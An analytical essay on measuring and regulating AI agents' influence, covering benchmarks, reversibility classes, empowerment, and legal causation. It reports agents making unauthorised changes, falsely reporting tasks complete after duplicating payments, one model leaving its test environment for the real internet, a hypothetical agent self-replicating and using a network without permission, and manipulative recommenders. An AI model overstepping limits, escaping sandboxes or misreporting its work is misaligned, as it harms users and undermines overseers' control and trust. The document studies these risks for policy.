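Resistance to gaming is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use SafeLife's side-effect score only for testing, because agents trained on it would learn to protect green cells without becoming careful in general. A legislature can't easily keep its formula secret, and developers who knew it would have a strong incentive to train on it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a similar warning about empowerment, a related measure of an agent's control over its future.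 Splitting a task among several agents could also defeat a limit on impact, as it could a limit on actions. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs may have a large impact together.

Most impact measures also have no natural point at which an effect becomes serious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses this by proposing two reference points. The baseline value is how good things would be, according to human preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is how good they would be in a world that developed with no connection to those preferences, such as one arranged at random. An agent's harm depends on how far it moves things from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

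Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might reduce the value to 99.99, which is harmful but not catastrophic, while an agent that reduced it to 40 would have undone most of what people had built. A threshold on this scale would mean the same thing for every system. But calculating a score requires a complete account of what people value, and Marklund and colleagues intend the definition for theoretical work. The definition could help legislators explain what a threshold is for, but an inspector could not use it to score System C.

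Impact measures are more promising for comparing agents of the same type. A regulator could run several invoice-processing agents in the same simulated office, with the same goals and baseline, and see which ones caused the most irreversible damage. It would have to change the details of the test regularly so that developers could not train their agents for it.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could also be used as a sign that the agent should ask a human. A law could require this of agents that handle money or delete records. Each developer would choose a measure and show that it reliably stopped the agent before serious mistakes, and the regulator would not have to compare numbers between developers.

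## What tests of language-model agents can measure

Researchers have already built simulated offices for comparing agents, though they built them for research rather than law enforcement. Others have proposed ways to grade how hard an action is to undo and to estimate how much an agent can change its environment. One developer has published figures on what its customers' agents do.

### Counting changes that nobody authorised

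*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper from October, introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that involve email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task has a starting state, an instruction, a test for success, and a list of the changes the user has authorised. After the agent has worked on the task with simulated tools, a program checks what it did:

1. The program extracts every action that changed something, and notes which item changed and whether anyone outside the organisation could see it.
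2. It replays those changes on the starting state to find out whether the agent met the goal.
3. It counts any change that is not on the authorised list as a breach. The only exception is marking an email as read after dealing with it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint, which also has an open internal ticket. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket. The program recorded the goal as met and the comment as a breach.

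The eleven models, which were among the most capable early in 2026, made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs counted as meeting the goal. Of the 252 runs behind the second figure, 192 came from 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the models guessed when they should have asked. For example, the user asks for an email from Alice to be forwarded when two of her emails fit the description, and the agent should ask which one before changing anything. These tasks have no goal for the program to test, so it counts every run as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs contained an unauthorised change.

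DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, so a firm that compared them on task success alone would have no reason to prefer either. But DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent, and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

SABench compares an agent's actual influence with its permitted influence. Only the agent changes the simulated office, so the starting state shows how the office would have looked without the agent and can serve as the baseline without dispute. SABench does not measure the size of an effect. It labels breaches that outsiders can see, but an email to the wrong customer gets the same label whether it contains a lunch menu or a list of passwords.

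People also have to decide what counts as authorised. Three volunteers who had not seen the program's verdicts judged 106 changes. They reached no majority on 28, and their majority verdict matched the program's on 72 of the other 78. The overall breach rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent if only breaches visible to outsiders count. It would be zero for an agent whose owner had authorised everything. For example, if the owner of System C, the invoice agent, let it pay anyone any amount, no payment could be a breach. A legal limit on breaches would therefore need a separate limit on what owners may authorise.

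### Payments sent twice

SABench counts two identical changes as one, so it doesn't measure repetition, which may be the main problem for an agent that handles money. Suppose System C sends a payment and the bank's server doesn't respond. The payment may have gone through or failed, or it may still be on its way.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, created such faults in a simulation called LIMBO and counted duplicates from a ledger of everything that took effect. When frontier models told to act exactly once could check the records to see whether their first attempt had worked, they duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the records did not yet show it, so the models often tried again, and both requests took effect in 56 per cent of runs.

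The best remedy was to have tools accept a unique key with each request, so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. When every tool did this, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent without any change to the models. An agent's influence can thus depend on the company that designed the payment tool, and the AI Act mostly does not cover such companies. Li also found that agents reported the task as complete in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so a regulator would need the bank's records, rather than the agent's report, to find out what an agent had done.

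### Grading actions by how hard they are to undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five "reversibility classes" for the actions that tools allow.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the user can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
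| R2, compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take the effect back or make up for it | Never act alone |

Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. Rules can then lower the class for particular uses, so a database tool that can delete records might count as R0 for a simple search. An unclassified tool normally counts as R4. Sending information to outsiders is always R4, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools this way with AI help, and put 62 per cent in R0 and 21.5 per cent in R4.

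Reversibility is only one part of severity. An €80,000 payment and a €5 payment could belong to the same reversibility class, and an effect that someone can eventually compensate for may do serious damage first. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and do not offer the classes as a substitute for judging severity.

In their evaluation, Sufi rated 148 of the 536 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with the original class for 75 and chose a higher one for 67. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which are probably the hardest to classify, so the disagreement rate for all 536 may be lower. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see a change or who could reverse it, and two inspectors would probably disagree about the same questions.

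Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when a program based on the classes would have stopped to ask a human. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. The program would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. But all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak, so they are better evidence for watching for leaks than for grading actions by how easily someone can undo them. The program also would not have saved people work, since it would have asked for approval 1,904 times in ordinary runs, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule.

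The most useful results came from trying to undo the agent's actions. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake, but it also erased any edits a colleague had made since. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A tool's general class can therefore be wrong for a particular office. A regulator who relied on these classes would need evidence that recovery works where the agent operates.

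### Measuring attainable influence in bits

A list of tools and their classes gives some idea of an agent's attainable influence, but it does not combine them into a single quantity. Empowerment does. This is the measure that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested might make their efficacy scale more exact. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors later detect. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as

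E = max I(A; S)

A is the action and S is the later state of the agent's sensors. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. "Max" means that the agent chooses among its actions in the proportions that make this number largest.

Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, the first of which turns on a red lamp and the second a green one. Anyone who sees the lamp knows which switch the agent pressed, which answers one yes-or-no question, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If both switches turn on the red lamp, its empowerment is 0 bits. If each switch lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits. When each action always has the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart, so eight possible outcomes give 3 bits.

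The agent does not have to press either switch to have this empowerment, so empowerment measures attainable influence. However, it includes only effects that the agent can sense. If System C's mistakes bankrupted a supplier and the agent never learned of it, the bankruptcy would add nothing to its score. To count such effects, a regulator would have to replace the agent's sensors with some record of what happens to other people. The score also depends on how many future steps the calculation includes and how accurate its model of the world is.

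### Estimating empowerment from an agent's text

Nobody can list every state that an agent on the web could reach, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses a more practical measure called effective empowerment. This is the information that an agent's actions carry about future states when the agent behaves as it usually does. It therefore measures the control an agent exercises, which may be much less than it could attain. For example, an agent that could break out of its test environment but never tries would not get a higher score for that ability.

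The estimate of an action's influence comes from written records of many runs. A program takes the situation at one moment in a run, the agent's action at that moment, and something the agent observed later, and converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. One part of the program learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of alternatives, using only the situation before the action. Another part learns to do the same using both the situation and the action. If including the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the estimated influence is high.

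In two puzzles simple enough for the researchers to calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates were close to the true ranking, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The researchers then tested four models on four kinds of simulated website. On three of them, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward for their tasks, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94, but each correlation is based on only four models. There was no such relationship on the shopping site, and the correlation across all 16 combinations of model and site was only 0.39.

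Some high scores came from behaviour that did not help with the task. In a customer service test for a retailer, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the program counted as influence. On the simulated Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the simulation for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs. The researchers treat its score as artificially high because the model was failing its tasks. A regulator might disagree, because an agent that leaves its test environment has more influence than its developer intended. The developer of System D would want to know if it did this.

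The method may be more useful for finding important moments within a run. In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could enter a shop's administration panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment is never negative, but an estimate can be.) An alarm based on these estimates could alert a human when an agent gains new access, even if nobody had listed that kind of access in advance.

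### Why the number depends on how designers divide up actions

Empowerment has a more basic problem as a legal measure. If an agent takes T steps and can choose among |A| actions at each step, its empowerment cannot exceed T × log₂|A|. A designer can raise that limit by dividing the same powers into smaller actions.

Suppose System C can make one payment of between €1 and €500. If it must pay in whole euros, it has 500 possible amounts and about 9 bits of empowerment. If it can also specify cents, it has nearly 50,000 amounts and about 15.6 bits, although the most it can lose is still €500. Another agent that can only do nothing or transfer the firm's whole balance to a stranger has 1 bit, so by this measure it has the least influence even though it can empty the account.

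*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. In its example, a machine decides which controls a person can use for three steps. It can unlock either seven switches that do nothing she cares about or controls that let her achieve any of four goals. The useless switches give her 9 bits of empowerment, and the useful controls give her 3.70. A measure of how likely she is to achieve each goal would rank the useful controls higher, but someone has to list the goals, which is also a difficulty with attainable utility preservation.

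Designers could try to agree on a standard unit of action. For an office agent, one unit might be a keystroke, a command or a complete payment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extended the calculation to surroundings that vary smoothly, such as a robot's position, but still assumed that someone could divide the agent's actions into separate units. Converting text into numbers helps when two sentences describe the same situation in different words, but it does not determine which unit of action to count.

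### What agents do in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest source here on agents outside the laboratory. It analyzes 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. It also examines sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and staff could not read the underlying conversations.

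About 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, but in 67 per cent for complex ones.

These figures are reassuring, but several things limit them:

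- Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.
- Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests.
- Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a mistake is often easy to find and reverse.
- Anthropic could not link customers' separate calls into complete tasks.

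Because the data do not link calls from the same task, the 0.8 per cent of calls that are irreversible cannot be converted into a share of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread at random across calls, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would lower that chance, but the data cannot show by how much.

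Waghmare and Sufi classified more than a fifth of the tools in their study as irreversible, while fewer than one in a hundred of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled were irreversible. The definitions and the sets of tools differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but part of the gap is probably the difference between what agents could do and what they usually do.

A count of approvals would miss much of the human supervision of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic argues from this that governments should not require a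 human to approve every action. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence does support its point about counting approvals.

The February figures may be out of date. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

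### What a regulator could require before and after release

Before release, a regulator could require developers to list an agent's tools, give each a reversibility class, and show that the claimed method of recovery works. It could also require a test like SABench. Someone other than the developer would have to write the authorised lists and change the tasks regularly. Both requirements fit System C well, but they would need repeating when the firm connected the agent to its bank account. A developer could also run the empowerment estimate before release to find moments that deserve a closer look. The estimate would be a poor legal threshold as long as its result depends on how someone divides up the actions.

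Breach tests could also show a regulator roughly how much useful work it would give up by requiring a safeguard, at least in a simulated office. In SABench, three models committed 52 to 71 per cent fewer breaches when told to stop and ask before making certain changes, but the rate at which they met the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Other facts emerge only after release, including which tools customers connect, how closely people supervise their agents, and what the agents change. No single company sees all of this. When an agent makes a payment, for example, the model's developer sees the request, while the firm using the agent and its bank see where the money went. A duty to report actual influence would therefore have to fall partly on the firms that use agents.

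None of these methods has been shown to predict harm. SABench measures whether agents obey an authorised list, and the empowerment estimates track success at tasks. Waghmare and Sufi write that their evidence does not show a reduction in real-world harm, and Anthropic did not compare its risk scores with later damage. There is also little evidence that safety tests for agents all measure the same quality. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four existing tests and found almost no agreement about which models were safer. The rankings scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), a result that chance could easily produce. The four tests covered three kinds of risk, so each might still predict its own kind of harm.

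To find out whether test scores predict how agents behave after release, researchers would have to compare agents' scores before release with what the same agents did afterwards in similar jobs. The incidents of 2026 are too few and too varied for that comparison. Smaller errors, such as payments to the wrong supplier, happen more often and could provide an answer sooner if firms had to report them.

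## Whose influence it is, and which effects count

Suppose the business behind System C, the invoice agent, had a perfect record of every payment and every changed file. A regulator would still have to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, how to divide a loss among several agents, and which changes matter.

### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, "if their actions influenced the world in a different way".

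One of their examples is a thermostat connected to a heater. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

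The test can also be an experiment. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, the mouse's chances of getting it are:

Going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

Going left: (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30

If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, the two chances swap. A mouse passes the test if it learns of the change and starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

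An inspector could run a similar test on System C by swapping what its "pay" and "cancel" commands do to invoices and updating the instructions for both. An agent based on a language model would probably switch commands. System A, the bank's credit scorer, would output the same probabilities even if the loan officer began refusing everyone with a high score. It is therefore not an agent by itself, although the bank and the scorer together might be.

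This matches how most people use the word "agent", so the test could help a legislature define the term. It would be a poor guide to how strict the duties should be, because System A fails it despite largely determining who gets a loan, while a program that learns to play a board game might pass without affecting anyone.

A developer could also use the test to argue that the product it released is not an agent. Most reinforcement learning systems have to be retrained before they adapt, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as an agent but not the finished policy. A statute that used the test would need to include the process that created the system.

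### Agency and the observer's frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that any test can identify agents independently of the observer's choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

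An observer could draw a thermostat's boundary in several places. They could also say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, just as they could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. Whether such goals are meaningful depends on the observer's criterion, such as whether talking about goals helps to explain what the object does.

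Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues in support, and the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes. Their method gives a definite answer once the variables are listed, but experiments don't determine which ones to include. Abel and colleagues go further by calling the choice of frame "arbitrary". Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

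A regulator's choice of frame need not be arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a driver doing 60 miles an hour is not moving relative to her passenger, but speed limits work because the law measures speed against the road. A legislature could likewise fix a frame for AI agents that suits the law's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent wrongful payments, the boundary of System C should include its tools and permissions, because the language model alone can't pay anyone.

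The statute would have to define the boundary of the system it regulates, since companies would otherwise choose whichever boundary reduced their duties. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes assessing agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. A regulator that graded agency instead of influence would still need to know which system to grade.

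Determining how many agents a system contains is harder than finding the boundary of a single agent. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a human and a robot with the same goal, it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They treat this as an error to fix, but a regulator might welcome the same result for System D, the group of agents under test, because its agents work together.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the legal problem with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent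 that approved the route. The copies could count as one agent or many.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to establish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that misbehaved. They propose to establish both through an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate.

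A regulatory trigger mostly needs thin identity, because people and companies file safety plans and pay for tests. Thick identity matters if penalties on humans fail to control what agents do. Arbel and colleagues expect such penalties to fail, and predict that competition would push algorithmic corporations towards coherent goals. That prediction rests on an untested argument about incentives.

### When removing one agent changes nothing

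Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, which is known as the "but for" test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had sold heroin to a long-time drug user, who died after taking several drugs. Medical experts called the heroin a contributing factor but could not say that the user would have lived without it. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug. The Supreme Court held that this phrase requires but-for causation, and noted that Congress could have written "contributing" factor but had not.

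An AI law that applied when damage "results from" an agent's action might receive the same reading. That would be a problem when agents act together. Suppose two firms' agents share a server and, at the same moment, each sends a command to delete the same customer database. If either agent had done nothing, the other would still have deleted the database, so on a strict but-for test neither of them caused the loss.

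Courts in Britain, the United States and similar legal systems do not accept this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they hold each culpable person liable when each one's act would have been enough to cause the harm, and also when there were three causes and any two would have been enough. *Burrage* left open whether the drug statute has such an exception. A comment in the Harvard Law Review points out that without one, the longer sentence might apply to nobody when each of several drugs was enough to kill.

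Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is decisive, so its responsibility is 1. Each of the agents that deleted the database would have a responsibility of 1/2.

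This number doesn't have to determine what anyone pays. Chockler and Halpern mention the American rule of joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from one wrongdoer if the other has no money.

### Dividing a loss between three agents

Suppose three agents in System D break into another company's computer and cause €90,000 of damage. Agent 1 supplies the password, which no other agent has. Agents 2 and 3 each open a way out of the test environment, and either one would have been enough.

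The simplest method is to remove one agent at a time and see how much the loss would fall. Without Agent 1 there would be no loss, so its contribution is €90,000. Without Agent 2, the break-in would still succeed through Agent 3's route, so Agent 2's contribution is zero. Agent 3's contribution is zero for the same reason.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over every order in which the agents could have joined. In each order, the agent whose arrival makes the break-in possible bears the whole loss. There are six orders:

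- In the order 1, 2, 3, Agent 2 completes the break-in.
- In the order 1, 3, 2, Agent 3 completes it.
- In the other four orders, Agent 1 completes it.

Agent 1's share is therefore 4/6 of €90,000, or €60,000, and the others' shares are €15,000 each. The general formula for agent i is

share of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, S is any group without agent i, |S| is its size, and v is the loss that a group would cause.

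| Agent | Loss avoided by removing it alone | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, password | €90,000 | 1 | €60,000 |
| 2, a way out | €0 | 1/2 | €15,000 |
| 3, another way out | €0 | 1/2 | €15,000 |

Removal alone can also assign too much. If all three agents had been necessary for the loss, removing any one would have prevented it, so their contributions would have added up to €270,000. Shapley values always add up to the total being divided, which makes them attractive for sharing damages.

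One fault of the Shapley value is that an agent's blame can rise when it adopts a better policy, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats a related objection, that agents may receive more blame because they contribute more to the task.

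A collision example shows how the incentives could go wrong. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. A crash would have happened anyway with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide. Mu and Najib calculate each group's contribution by assuming that any car outside the group does its best to avoid a crash:

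First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. That seems fair after a crash, but it means the manufacturer can reduce its car's responsibility by making the car less safe. If it fitted worse brakes, so that the first car also failed to stop with a probability of 0.6, the same calculation would give each car 0.32, which is half the first car's original responsibility.

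The shares also depend on how the regulator counts the agents. If it counts Agents 1 and 2 as one because they run on the same model, that agent could have caused the whole loss without Agent 3. Its Shapley value is then €90,000, and Agent 3's falls from €15,000 to zero, although Agent 3 behaved the same way. The definition of causation can also affect how much responsibility each agent bears. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested several definitions in a card game. Correcting for cases that violated two plausible conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method.

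For System D, the regulator can avoid most of this by looking at the developer. The break-in would not have happened without the developer's test, so the regulator can hold the developer responsible for the whole loss, whichever agent contributed most to it.

That solution is not available when the agents, models and tools belong to different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that the AI Act's requirement that providers disclose information to one another does not solve it. Exact Shapley values would not help much either, because someone would have to estimate the loss for every possible group of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. A legislature would do better to name in advance who answers for an agent's actions, such as the firm that gave it access, and let that party recover money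 from the others.

### Large influence and harm

Because a large effect may be a good one, researchers have tried to define harm separately, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Jonathan Richens and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

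Any benefit counts as zero, so it cannot cancel out a harm to someone else.

They illustrate the definition with two medical treatments for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but the first treatment kills nobody. If the reaction is unrelated to who would have recovered untreated, then for every 100 patients given the second treatment, it kills 10 who would have lived without it.

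Among 100 patients, one treatment improves 30 outcomes and worsens none, while another improves 40 and worsens 10. The regulator needs to know about those 10, but a simple measure of influence, such as the total number of outcomes changed, would not show them, and neither would the survival rate.

Nobody can observe who the 10 patients are, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Estimating their number requires a causal model, and two reasonable models may give different numbers. The estimate also requires a default action, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a baseline for an impact measure.

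Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), argue that comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise is not enough to identify harm. Suppose one agent deletes a database a minute before another agent would have done so. The owner ends up no worse off than if the first agent had done nothing, but most people would say the first agent harmed her. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a richer definition of causation, similar to the one behind Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

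They also compare the outcome with a default level of well-being, which can depend on what people are entitled to expect. If System C pays a supplier the agreed price but not the bonus that System C's owner sometimes adds, the supplier is worse off than it might have been. But if the agreed price is the default, the supplier has not been harmed.

This makes the definition more accurate but harder to use as a trigger for regulation. Courts already decide what people were entitled to expect, but usually after something has gone wrong and with evidence from both sides. Before release, a provider can more easily establish that an agent can delete a database than establish what people are entitled to expect.

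### Persuasion and manipulation

When influence passes through another person, that person's own choice sometimes breaks the chain of causation under the common law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a later human act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability if the later person acted voluntarily, with great culpability, and independently of any motive the wrongdoer supplied. A chatbot that talks someone into a crime may supply the motive, so this rule would not automatically excuse the company behind it. The case for a break is even weaker when a loan officer nearly always follows a credit score, which is close to the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

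Some systems also have an incentive to change people. A recommender system, which chooses what a user sees next, might get more clicks by nudging users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views may be easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that this might not work if the developer built the user model from past clicks, because the model may already reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. The recommender would then adapt if people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, which by their test is a sign of goal-directed influence.

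In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate such influence before a recommender is released. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They compared the predicted changes with "safe shifts", such as how preferences would have developed without the recommender's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained to keep preference changes close to the safe shifts avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

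Those users were simulated, and real preferences are much harder to observe. Someone also has to decide which shifts in preferences are safe. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit and a teacher who gets a student interested in chemistry both change what someone wants. A regulator who measured only the size of the shift would treat both as problems.

The AI Act deals with this by banning certain methods of influence when they lead to serious harm. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, a system falls under the ban on manipulation if it meets all these conditions:

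- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

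A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation.

This is a test of influence, and a much stricter one than the clause in the Act's definition of AI. It requires that a person made a decision they would not have made without the technique, and it covers effects the provider did not intend, as long as the technique is of a banned kind. The chatbot that helps a smoker to quit would be outside it, because honest advice is not a manipulative technique and quitting is not a harm.

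Influence will be difficult to prove. Suppose a lender shows 1,000 customers an ordinary web page, and 50 take out an expensive loan. It shows another 1,000 similar customers a chatbot that invents a deadline, and 80 take out the loan. The chatbot has probably caused about 30 extra loans, but the comparison can't show which 30 of the 80 borrowers would otherwise have refused. The Act's references to groups of people and to likely harm may let a regulator rely on this kind of evidence, but a customer seeking compensation for her own loan would have a harder case.

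The ban also limits conduct rather than requiring precautions. It makes manipulation unlawful, but it does not directly require the developer of System B, the chat-only frontier model, to estimate before release how the model changes its readers' beliefs.

### Environmental review as a precedent

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes duties depend on expected effects. A federal agency must prepare a detailed statement before it takes a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Building a dam can qualify, and so can permitting a private company to build a railway. This requirement does not depend on the technology the project uses.

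Agencies deal with the vagueness of "significantly" in stages. They exempt categories of action that normally have no significant effects. If an action is not exempt and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter assessment. It then either finds no significant impact or prepares the full statement. An AI regulator could do the same by exempting agents that can only read files, asking for a short assessment of agents that can change things, and keeping the full review for agents whose effects could be serious.

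The precedent also shows that a test of effects can produce a lot of argument. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had found it inadequate because it did not fully examine the effects of more oil drilling at one end of the journey and more refining at the other.

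The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the regulator could focus on the railway itself and did not have to assess separate projects that the railway might encourage, even if they were foreseeable. The project's own effects may still count when they occur far away, such as pollution carried down a river. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how far their reviews should extend.

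For System B, a developer could similarly argue that its project is the model, and that an invoice agent another firm builds on it is that firm's project. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Court relied partly on the railway regulator's lack of authority over drilling or refining, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can set conditions for its customers and suspend their accounts. The argument would be stronger for a developer that had let anyone download the model and could no longer control its use.

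Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, examines what would happen if the law required similar assessments for algorithms. He identifies two goals: making firms consider and reduce social harms early, and creating records that policymakers can learn from. He expects the first to be difficult, because only the firm has the expertise and information to assess its own system, and its wish to profit and avoid liability will affect the assessment. The second can succeed even if compliance is incomplete.

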